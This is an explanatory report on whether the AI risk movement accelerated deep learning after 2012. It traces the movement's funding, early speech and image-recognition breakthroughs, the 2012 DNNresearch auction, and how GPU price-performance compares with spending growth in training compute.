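# Would deep learning have advanced as fast after 2012 without the AI risk movement?

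## What exactly is being compared, and who counts as the AI risk movement?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence behind today's chatbots, image generators and translation software. It took off in 2012, when a program from the University of Toronto won a well-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Within about ten years, deep learning programs had gone from labelling photographs to writing essays and computer code. Three companies did much of the later work: DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Over the same period, a small group of writers, researchers and donors argued that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. Some of them helped found, fund or staff each of the three companies.

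The people who feared advanced AI may also have hastened it. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* that the best companies at building AI "got started by AI safety proponents, for AI safety related reasons". He compared this to Greenpeace and Exxon belonging to one community and going to the same parties. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who run LessWrong, a web forum where much of the worry about AI took shape, wrote that "we had a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", though they were unsure whether a world without the three companies would be better. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted them in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* and called the "Doomsters" de facto the greatest accelerationists. His reasoning was partly different, since he expected talk of doom to put the national security establishment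 in charge of AI.

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers train it on examples instead of writing its rules, using a procedure that adjusts the parameters until the outputs come closer to the right ones. Nearly all of this is multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for video games, do thousands of these calculations at once. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. For language models, a rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every word or word fragment of training text. Training a model with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion fragments, roughly the figures for OpenAI's GPT-3, therefore takes about 3 × 10²³ operations. Scaling means improving a model mainly by giving it more parameters, data and training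 compute. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time.

### The movement and its size

The AI risk movement is the organisations, writers, researchers and funders who, from about 2000, argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic and tried to reduce that danger. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded its oldest organisation, the Singularity Institute, in July 2000. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's official purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", which meant building advanced AI safely itself. Its aim later became reducing the risk from AI that others might build. It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in February 2013, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*.

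The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the second organisation, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at Oxford in 2005. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years, and that they spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a main subject around 2011, after one chapter of Bostrom's planned book on existential risk outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. FHI also helped to start a group blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2006, and Yudkowsky's posts there became the initial material for LessWrong.

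The movement later gained more money and better-connected people. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, ran conferences and gave research grants. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money or careers), made AI safety a focus area in 2016. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. Before that, the field had relied on a few rich donors, chiefly the investor Peter Thiel and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

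All this was tiny in 2012. Holden Karnofsky (2011), then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed staff of the Singularity Institute in early 2011 and noted spending of about $500,000 a year. According to his notes, the institute had four full-time employees, with salaries between $36,000 and $80,000, and Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 it had received over the previous year. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) describes a week-long research workshop with four participants. That month's fundraising appeal, MIRI's *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012), was meant to raise $230,000.

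The first estimate for the whole field is for 2014, when FHI and MIRI did almost all the work and spent $1.75 million between them, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Figures compiled by AI Impacts show that a single computing division of the US National Science Foundation had $184.9 million that year, about a hundred times as much, excluding company spending. Safety researchers also remained far outnumbered. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) cites a count by the effective altruist writer Benjamin Todd of roughly 100 safety researchers in 2022, up from about 30 in 2017, compared with more than 100,000 people working to make AI more capable.

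A group of that size can hardly have sped up deep learning through its own research, and it mostly wasn't trying to. MIRI's technical agenda included little on deep learning. When Karnofsky remarked in 2011 that the institute had little to show in the way of patents or commercial innovations, the staff replied that releasing knowledge generally useful for building advanced AI could work directly against their mission. Karnofsky doubted this and suggested benign areas such as speech recognition and translation software. The staff still disagreed, though they said their view could change. If the movement did hasten AI, it did so through persuasion, introductions and early money, by reaching the few people who could start or finance something large. Headcount is a poor guide to that kind of influence, because reaching one or two of the right people can be enough. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder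 of the newly created DeepMind, spoke at FHI's first conference on AI in January 2011.

A careless definition of the movement can decide the question in advance. *Timeline of AI safety* lists OpenAI among the safety organisations of its period. By that definition, the movement built some of the world's leading AI systems and therefore sped up their development. It makes more sense to exclude the companies and treat their existence as something the movement may have caused. Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, then counts as a member for having argued early that machine superintelligence was dangerous, and DeepMind counts as a possible effect of Legg's worry.

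### Two histories without the movement

People also worried about AI independently of the movement, so some of this worry would exist even without its institutes, forums and conferences. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote about machines with purposes their makers could not control. In 1965, I. J. Good called an ultraintelligent machine the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the danger at some length in a 2004 book, apparently without drawing on Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

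This report compares the real history with two counterfactuals. The narrow one removes the movement's organisations, writings, events and money, but individuals may still come to worry about AI on their own. The broad one also removes that worry, so nobody founds or funds a laboratory because of it.

The movement's estimated effect through Elon Musk depends on which counterfactual is used. Musk began warning about AI in public in 2014, the year of Bostrom's book, and helped to found OpenAI in 2015 with the stated aim of making AI safe. In the narrow counterfactual, there is no book and no Future of Life Institute, but Musk still knows people who are building AI, and could quite easily have become alarmed and funded a rival laboratory anyway. The movement's effect through him might then be close to zero. In the broad counterfactual, the alarm about AI never arises, so OpenAI's stated motive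 is gone and the effect looks large. Astral Codex Ten, however, attributes Musk's part to a "usual pattern of doing cool-sounding things on impulse", which wouldn't require any fear of AI, so even this larger effect is uncertain.

The fullest picture of the broad counterfactual is a piece of fiction, *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do.) It imagines a world in which Yudkowsky never spoke to Bostrom, Hassabis or Sam Altman (OpenAI's chief executive) and no prominent scientist was ever afraid of AI. The Toronto program still wins its contest, but investment grows more slowly, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. Language models grow out of machine translation work at Google, Microsoft and some Chinese companies, and the public hardly notices them until 2025. Then somebody discovers that scaling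 works, on hardware that is much better by then, and the imagined world quickly catches up with ours. The essay concedes that "none of this is evidence".

Its set-up also removes the ambition to build AGI along with the worry about it, because nobody in the story takes AGI seriously outside science fiction. In the real world, people could have the ambition without the worry. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published popular books in 1999 and 2005 that forecast superhuman machines and welcomed them, and a Kurzweil reader with money and no fears could have backed a company like DeepMind. The broad counterfactual should include such people, since leaving them out will make the movement look more important than it was.

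### What "just as fast" can mean

One could compare at least four dates across these histories: when serious investment began, when someone first trained a model with a given amount of compute, when a given capability appeared, and when products reached the public. Some of these dates might differ more between the histories than others.

Suppose the movement persuaded a few investors to start five years early. Chips are expensive in those first years, so the money doesn't buy much. If the computing speed that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, a company that starts five years later gets four times as much for its money. It can also use whatever useful methods other people have published in the meantime. Researchers call such a stock of unused hardware, money or methods an overhang. The later company might match the early starter's results only months after the early starter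 achieved them. In that case, the movement would have brought investment forward by five years but capability by less than one. The size of the movement's effect therefore depends heavily on how much of the delay a late starter makes up, which is an empirical question.

Products can also appear later than the capabilities they use. OpenAI unveiled GPT-3 in 2020, but most people first encountered a model from that family when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In 2019, the company initially withheld the full version of GPT-2, an earlier model, which set off a debate about what laboratories should disclose. Worry about misuse can evidently delay a release without delaying the research behind it. A well-timed product can also bring in money that speeds up later research.

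From here on, "acceleration" means how many months or years earlier a capability arrived than it would have without the AI risk movement. It is negative if the movement delayed the capability, and it can differ from one capability to the next. For example, a two-year lead in game-playing programs in 2016 might have disappeared by the time ChatGPT was released.

### Why the history doesn't settle it

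A careful historian could establish who introduced whom, who provided the money and what reasons they gave. But what would have happened without these people depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing soon after. If a rival was three months behind, removing the first company would delay progress by about three months, however sincere its founders were.

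Participants' own records sometimes show how replaceable they thought they were. On 1 October 2022 Altman wrote to OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model, of roughly GPT-3's ability and able to run on people's own computers, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability was a competing start-up. Willison (2026) reproduces the email, which came out in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. Altman plainly expected someone else to release a similar model if OpenAI didn't. But he added that such a release makes it harder for new efforts to get funded. A leading company can reduce the number of rivals that would have replaced it, so the absence of an obvious substitute in the historical record is weak evidence that none would have appeared.

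Overlapping causes also complicate the comparison. If either DeepMind or OpenAI alone would have been enough to convince the big technology companies that general AI was worth pursuing, removing just one of them would change little, but removing both could cause a long delay. Adding up their separate effects would give almost nothing, which is the wrong answer if both companies owed their existence to the movement. The comparison must therefore be with a world that lacks the whole movement, and the result depends on who remains in it.

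Guesses about who would remain without the movement vary widely. Discussing a future slowdown, Astral Codex Ten asks whether the reader would rather see OpenAI reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook in 2044, but says that the dates are invented and the gap might be thirty years. Most of the disagreement about the past is likewise over how much later other developers would have made the same progress.

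The answer matters to anyone judging early efforts to build the field. A donor to the Singularity Institute or FHI in 2008 was paying for research, a community and a set of arguments, and may also have unknowingly helped bring about the frontier labs. If those labs or their equivalents would have appeared a few months later anyway, the donation helped build a research field with little loss of time for its work. If the labs came many years early, the same donation helped take away time the field needed. The baseline also has to be the same for benefits and harms. A safety team inside OpenAI counts as a benefit only if, without OpenAI, a company with no such team would have reached the same capabilities, so anyone who claims that benefit accepts that OpenAI was at least partly replaceable.

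### Dates for orientation

- **2009:** LessWrong opens.
- **2010:** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind.
- **2012:** The Toronto network, AlexNet, wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest.
- **2014:** Google buys DeepMind; Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **2015:** The Future of Life Institute holds its Puerto Rico conference; Musk, Altman and others found OpenAI.
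- **2016:** DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol; Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area.
- **2017:** Google researchers publish the transformer, the network design behind later language models.
- **2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2.
- **2020:** OpenAI unveils GPT-3.
- **2021:** Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff found Anthropic.
- **2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

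## What set off the investment in deep learning between 2009 and 2014?

The first large companies to adopt deep learning wanted it for speech recognition. Speech recognisers in the 2000s cut a recording into very short slices, estimated which fragment of a speech sound each slice belonged to, and then joined the fragments into words. They made the estimates with Gaussian mixture models, which describe each sound as a blend of bell curves and which engineers had been tuning for decades. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto replaced these models with a deep neural network, in which units are arranged in several layers and each layer works on the output of the one before.

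The gain was small at first. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) recall in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* that the network only slightly beat the best existing single system on a small test. But researchers at Microsoft went through the errors and found that the two systems got different things wrong, which was a reason to keep going. By 2012 Microsoft, Google and IBM had all tried deep networks on large speech tasks. Together with the Toronto group, they published the results in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, where Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) give these error rates:

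| Task | Company | Hours of speech used to train the network | Error, older method | Error, deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | Microsoft | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Switchboard telephone conversations | Microsoft | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Broadcast news | IBM | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Google Voice Input | Google | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| YouTube videos | Google | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

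On Voice Input, Google's older system made more errors than the neural network, even though it was trained on much more speech. On Switchboard, the older method needed 2,000 hours of speech and several extra rounds of processing to reach a word error rate of 18.6%, which the network matched with 309 hours.

The training method that Hinton's group in Toronto originally used turned out to matter less than people first thought. The group had trained the layers one at a time, without labels, to find good starting values for the parameters. According to Deng and colleagues, later work showed that random starting values of about the right size are good enough when there is plenty of labelled speech. The networks mainly needed labelled recordings, which the companies had, and fast hardware, which came from GPUs that sped up training by a factor of ten to a hundred. So if the Toronto group had never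 found its method, somebody else could have got similar results with a simpler one, perhaps somewhat later.

Microsoft and Google had an ordinary commercial interest in deep learning. Microsoft's first large test used queries people had spoken into their phones, and Google wanted to transcribe dictation and videos. Fewer errors made those products better, regardless of anyone's views on the long-term future of AI.

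### ImageNet and AlexNet

Computer vision changed next, at a yearly public contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. University researchers built ImageNet to cover most of the nouns in English. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the labels. By August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The contest, which began in 2010, used 1,000 of these categories and about 1.2 million training images. Its closest predecessor had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images in 2010.

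All the teams trained on the same photographs, and the organisers kept the answers for the test photographs secret. A program could make five guesses about each test photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. A team from the electronics company NEC won in 2010 with 28.2%, and one from Xerox won in 2011 with 25.8%. In both programs, engineers had chosen which visual features to measure, such as patterns of edges, and a simpler learning method then sorted the photographs by those features.

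In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet, the only deep network in the contest that year according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). Its error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo. The often-quoted figure of about 15% is for a version that the Toronto team trained with extra images. The runner-up did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, so the older methods had more or less stopped improving.

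AlexNet was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a picture so that it can recognise a pattern anywhere after learning it in one place. It had 60 million parameters and eight layers: five convolutional layers, then three in which every unit took input from the whole previous layer. A network that large can memorise its training photographs. To prevent this, the team used dropout, which switches off random units during training so that no unit can depend too much on particular others. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming graphics cards, which sold for about $500 each. The cards' memory limited the size of the network, and its designers expected faster GPUs and bigger datasets to improve the results without any new ideas.

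Other researchers switched to deep convolutional networks almost at once, and most entries in 2013 used them. That year 24 teams took part, more than in the previous three years combined. The winning error rate fell to 11.7% in 2013 and to 6.7% in 2014, when Google won. In 2015 it reached 3.57%, below the roughly 5% that *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives for a trained human. Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for their work on deep learning, later said that the field had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the 2012 contest.

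### Did it have to be AlexNet?

The boom probably depended on more than one contest entry by two students and their professor, since a group in Lugano, Switzerland, had been training convolutional networks on GPUs since at least January 2011. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) described a program that trained large networks in days instead of months. The group ran it on four gaming cards, two of them GTX 580s, the model Krizhevsky used.

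That summer the group won a contest in recognising traffic signs. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reports that the winning method had an error rate of 0.54%, half the human rate and a third of the next-best program's. It also describes a test on handwritten Chinese characters, with 938,679 training images in 3,755 classes. ImageNet's contest had only slightly more images and far fewer classes, although its photographs were much larger and more varied than the characters, which were 48 pixels across. The group estimated that training on the characters would have taken more than a year without GPUs.

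Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led the work, counts eight contest wins between 2009 and 2012 in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013). Two of the 2012 wins were for finding dividing cells in images of breast tissue and for tracing the outlines of neurons. Schmidhuber has argued for years that others get too much of the credit for deep learning, so this isn't a neutral history. But he also reports, in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), that another group nearly matched his in the qualifying round for the traffic sign contest. Lugano's error was 1.02%, while Pierre Sermanet and LeCun at New York University had 1.03%. Both groups were therefore getting excellent results from the same family of networks as AlexNet more than a year before it appeared.

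Recognizing traffic signs didn't start a bidding war because it was a narrow task, whereas ImageNet let the whole field watch the new method beat the old ones on ordinary photographs. The survey *Academic competitions* (2023) similarly describes the ImageNet contest as a catalyst and test bed for methods it did not produce. If Krizhevsky had not entered in 2012, a network from New York or Lugano would probably have won within a year or two. That is a guess, but the contest was open to anyone and the older programs had stopped improving much.

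The Lugano institute is connected to the AI risk movement through Shane Legg, who wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence there before co-founding DeepMind. But other people built the image networks, and for more modest purposes. A Swiss government innovation agency paid for part of the 2011 work through a project on filling in forms.

### Google's own start

Google also began investing in deep learning before AlexNet. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor, and the Google engineers Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado started the Google Brain project in 2011. In 2012 the team trained one network for three days on 16,000 processor cores, using ten million still images from YouTube. The images had no labels, yet one unit in the trained network responded strongly to cats' faces, which got the experiment into the newspapers.

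The project's software, DistBelief, ran many copies of a network at once on different parts of the data. Each copy calculated changes to the parameters and sent them to a central server, which applied them and sent back the new values. Copies often used slightly old values, but training still worked, as Deng and colleagues explain. This let Google get round the limits of single machines by using the thousands of ordinary processors it already owned.

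In 2013 Adam Coates, Ng and colleagues trained a network of about the same size, a billion parameters, more cheaply, taking a couple of days on three machines with four GPUs each. For this kind of training, Google's enormous cluster had put it only about a year ahead of a university group with GPUs.

Fear of AI is also unlikely to have motivated Ng as a founder. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

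### The auction at Lake Tahoe

A few days after the AlexNet paper appeared, Kai Yu, a researcher at the Chinese search company Baidu, emailed Hinton. Yu had been on the NEC team that won the first ImageNet contest, and had met Hinton at a workshop in Canada for the few people still interested in neural networks. A Baidu vice-president then offered $12 million to hire Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever for a few years. Metz (2021) reports in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* that Hinton asked whether he could look for other offers, and Baidu agreed. Hinton then founded DNNresearch, a start-up with no products and no plans to make any, because companies pay much more for a start-up than for three new employees.

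Four companies took part in the auction: Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a little-known two-year-old start-up. Hinton ran it by email in December 2012 from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe, during the field's main annual conference. After each bid, the others had an hour to raise it by at least $1 million. DeepMind could offer only its own shares and soon dropped out. Microsoft dropped out for good at about $22 million, and Baidu and Google continued to $44 million. The price was still rising when Hinton stopped the bidding and sold to Google, where he preferred to work.

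Of the four bidders, only DeepMind had a founder who belonged to the movement. The auction would have gone almost the same way without DeepMind, because the other three kept bidding up the price after it had left. Each of the large companies was also replaceable. If Google hadn't bid, Baidu could have bought DNNresearch for roughly half the price once Microsoft gave up. Baidu's offer started the auction, but two of its American rivals were already calling Hinton's office to ask what it would take to hire the team.

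Some people at Google knew of the movement. Peter Norvig, one of Google's directors of research, had spoken at the Singularity Institute's conference in 2007, and Ray Kurzweil, who had helped to start those conferences, joined Google in the same month as the auction. But Kurzweil was enthusiastic about superhuman AI, and Norvig described Google's approach to Hinton without reference to danger. He told MIT Technology Review for *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) that Google had offered Hinton the chance to run models a hundred times bigger than anyone else's.

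Metz likens the auction to a starting gun. Yu believed that bidding against American companies had taught Baidu's leaders how important deep learning would be. On the flight to Beijing, Yu sat with Li Deng, who had helped with Microsoft's bid, and the two discussed deep learning for hours without admitting that they had just been rivals. The bidders learned that the technology was valuable by seeing what their rivals would pay, and bids from any three rich companies would have had the same effect.

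### Laboratories and motives

Spending grew quickly over the next two years. Google announced the purchase of DNNresearch in March 2013. Facebook formed a deep learning group that September and hired LeCun to run it. Amazon opened a machine learning laboratory with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore, as the machine learning researcher Mikio Braun noted in *What is going on with DeepMind and Google?* Baidu set up an Institute of Deep Learning under Yu in 2013. In 2014 it opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley and hired Ng to lead its research.

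All these companies wanted to hire the same few people. Bengio estimated in early 2014 that there were only about 50 experts in deep learning worldwide, many of them still students. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, compared their pay with that of first-year NFL quarterbacks. The Economist reported in *Million-dollar babies* (2016) that technology companies including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals in 2015, four times more than in 2010. That figure covers all kinds of AI, so the amount spent on deep learning was smaller.

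The companies invested for commercial reasons. The search companies Google and Baidu and the social network Facebook all made most of their money from advertising. Their users were uploading huge numbers of photographs, videos and recordings that older software couldn't interpret. Software that could interpret them would improve search and help the companies decide what to show each user, including advertisements. Braun gave much the same explanation at the time, saying that deep learning worked well on images and sound, and that understanding them mattered a great deal to Google and Facebook.

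Speech recognition even led Google to design its own chips. In 2013 its engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the new speech networks would double the computing its data centres had to do. Google began work on a specialised processor, which it started using in its data centres in 2015. Building its own chips committed Google for years, and it did so to serve a product it already had.

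### How much of the boom was independent?

The case that deep learning developed independently of the AI risk movement is strong for the work up to 2012. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had kept working on neural networks through years when most researchers thought them a dead end. Part of their support came from a programme that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding in 2004, according to The Conversation's *AI 'cheating' scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport*. Google gave Hinton's research group $600,000 shortly before buying his company, according to the University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*. That gift alone was larger than the Singularity Institute's yearly budget in early 2011.

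These events would still have happened under the broad counterfactual. Ng and LeCun have been among the best-known sceptics about AI catastrophe. Hinton did become alarmed, but he said so publicly only in 2023, long after the work that made him famous. It is hard to find anyone in the speech projects, the ImageNet contest or the early Google Brain team who took part because they feared AI.

The year 2014 is less clear-cut because the largest deal of the period was for a company with ties to the AI risk movement. That January, Google bought DeepMind, reportedly for more than $400 million, about nine times what it had paid for DNNresearch. The Conversation names AlexNet and DeepMind's program that learned to play Atari video games as two results that brought deep learning to public attention.

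Some of that $400 million would have gone into deep learning anyway. Bengio thought Google wanted DeepMind mainly for its staff, who included about a dozen of the world's 50 or so deep learning experts. If DeepMind had never existed, most of them would have been working at universities or other companies, where the same buyers could have hired them. Facebook had also talked to DeepMind, and Braun suspected that it wanted a few of the researchers more than the company. Still, hiring a dozen people separately would probably have cost less and attracted less attention than buying them together, so DeepMind may have added to the excitement of 2014. It can't have influenced the decisions that brought Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Facebook into deep learning in 2012 and 2013.

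It is less clear whether this first wave of investment would have led to general-purpose models. Speech recognisers and image classifiers each do one job, and the companies paid for them because they needed that job done. Bengio told MIT Technology Review in 2014 that industry wanted to apply deep learning to particular tasks, which were "on the way towards AI, but still far from it".

Commercial competition encouraged scaling, at least for images. Baidu built a supercomputer to train larger image networks, and didn't need the AI risk movement to persuade it to do so. It entered the ImageNet contest in 2015 partly to show that the investment had paid off, but the organisers barred it for testing its program on the hidden answers more often than the rules allowed. The Conversation described Baidu's entry as scaling up existing solutions, on hardware that few universities could afford.

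A labelling contest has a fixed goal, and investors can tell from the scores whether their money is producing progress. In 2014 there was no such contest for general-purpose models, and no obvious product to fund them. Of the four bidders for Hinton's company, only DeepMind had general AI as its declared purpose.

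## How much of the pace was set by cheaper chips?

Cheaper chips set part of the pace of deep learning, but the willingness to buy more chips set a larger part. The AI risk movement can't have had much effect on the part set by cheaper chips. It had no role in designing the two gaming cards used to train AlexNet, which came from Nvidia, the largest maker of GPUs.

GPUs suit neural networks because each number in a layer's output is a sum that doesn't depend on the others. A GPU has thousands of simple cores that can compute these sums at the same time, so it finishes much sooner than an ordinary processor with a few sophisticated cores. Drawing a game scene is similar, since the chip repeats a short calculation for millions of pixels, many times a second.

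Until 2006, Nvidia's chips had separate circuits for different steps of drawing an image. That year the company replaced them with identical cores that could do a wider range of calculations, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that lets programmers use a GPU for work other than graphics. Scientists were early customers, and in 2008 Nvidia added circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which is precise enough for physical simulations and far more precise than neural networks need. It didn't add circuits for 16-bit arithmetic, which is faster and accurate enough for most deep learning, until 2016. A year later it added Tensor Cores, which multiply small tables of numbers directly. So for about four years after AlexNet, people trained networks on Nvidia chips whose arithmetic circuits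 were designed for games and science.

### How fast computing got cheaper

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. Researchers usually calculate it by dividing a chip's maximum speed, taken from its specifications, by its purchase price. This leaves out the cost of electricity, cooling and buildings, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* points out. Real programs also run below the maximum speed.

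The main estimates agree fairly well:

| Estimate | Chips | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs of all kinds | 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 2006–2021 | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit arithmetic | Nvidia datacentre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit arithmetic | Nvidia datacentre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
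| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that collects data on AI development, based its 2.1-year figure on few chips, and the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 3.1 years. Its researchers trusted the 2.5-year figure more. They suspected that AI laboratories had moved to better cards over time, which would make the hardware seem to improve faster than it did. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 datacentre GPUs, whose speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew by 62% a year. Launch prices rose by about 15% a year, so speed per dollar grew by only 41% a year.

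For the most recent estimate, Epoch AI divided the total computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. This measure of price-performance grew by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, wide enough to include some of the older rates. Growth was very uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. The estimate covers only three years, and that one change of product dominates them, so it is weak evidence of a trend. Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (2024), also from Epoch AI, gave a much lower estimate earlier.

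At the 2006–2021 rates, a dollar bought about 17 to 28 times as much computing speed in 2022 as in 2012.

### Chips against money

Training compute grew much faster than that. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Growth rates multiply, so the way to divide the credit is to compare their logarithms. With price-performance growing 1.49-fold a year, the hardware's share is:

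ln 1.49 / ln 5 = 0.40 / 1.61 ≈ 25%

The slower growth of 2006–2021 gives 18% to 21%. Cheaper chips therefore account for between a fifth and a quarter of the growth in training compute, and higher spending accounts for most of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold growth in compute per dollar gives about 5.2, close to the observed growth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a similar split over the past decade, with compute per dollar growing 1.5-fold a year and investment 2.5-fold.

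Developers spent the money on more chips and longer training. Epoch AI found that since 2018 the number of chips in a large training run has grown 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. In logarithmic terms, these account for about 41%, 33% and 27% of their combined growth. Developers also got better at keeping their chips busy, which added an estimated 1.1-fold a year, though that estimate is based on only 22 models. Longer runs cost money too, because they tie up chips that could be used for other work. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that on current trends developers will reach that length around 2027.

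The result is much the same for the years from AlexNet to GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations and that training GPT-3, less than eight years later, took 3.1 × 10²³, about 660,000 times as many. Over that time, the price-performance of chips improved roughly 9-fold to 13-fold. Developers supplied the remaining factor of 50,000 or more by buying more chips and running them longer. If they had kept to AlexNet's budget and waited for prices to fall, they would not have reached GPT-3's training compute until the 2050s at the earliest.

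A rich company could have bought enough computing to train GPT-3 long before 2020. At the speed AlexNet's cards achieved, about 80,000 of them could have done GPT-3's calculations in three months. At $500 each, they would have cost about $40 million, slightly less than Google paid for Hinton's three-person company. Servers, networks and power would have made the total much higher. But the project was impossible in 2012 because nobody knew how to train one network across 80,000 cards and the transformer didn't exist yet, not because of the price of chips.

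For a fixed budget, cheaper chips made models of a given size affordable on a fairly predictable schedule. But at the 2006–2021 rates, price-performance takes seven or eight years to improve tenfold, so a developer willing to spend ten times as much can train a model seven or eight years before a more cautious one could afford it. That willingness depends on what people expect a larger model to do, so a few founders or donors who expected a lot from larger models could have affected the pace.

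Scaling up probably took more conviction as the models grew. Epoch AI suggests that developers at first scaled up on small clusters of GPUs because the results were good, then slowed down at around 10²² operations because going further required large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Epoch is not confident in this explanation. If it is right, developers could keep scaling through fairly ordinary research decisions until the late 2010s, after which somebody had to commit to building a large machine.

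Companies without ties to the movement also spent heavily. The 2016 version of Google's translation system used 6.6 × 10²¹ operations, more than three times as many as the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol that year. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) found that Google's own laboratories, excluding DeepMind, led the growth in training compute for much of the 2010s. It also found that OpenAI and Meta each increased their largest training run about a million-fold in six years, while the average for notable AI systems grew about 4,000-fold. Meta's growth shows that a company could scale very quickly without the movement. But its largest run was never more than a sixth the size of the leader's, so it may have been following other companies' example.

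### Better methods, and who found them

Training a model to a given level of performance also takes less compute than it used to, because researchers have found better methods. The usual estimate of this algorithmic progress is about threefold a year. It draws on work by Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated the rate using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their result as the required compute halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to between 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold a year. The same paper cites a halving every nine months for image recognition, with an even wider interval.

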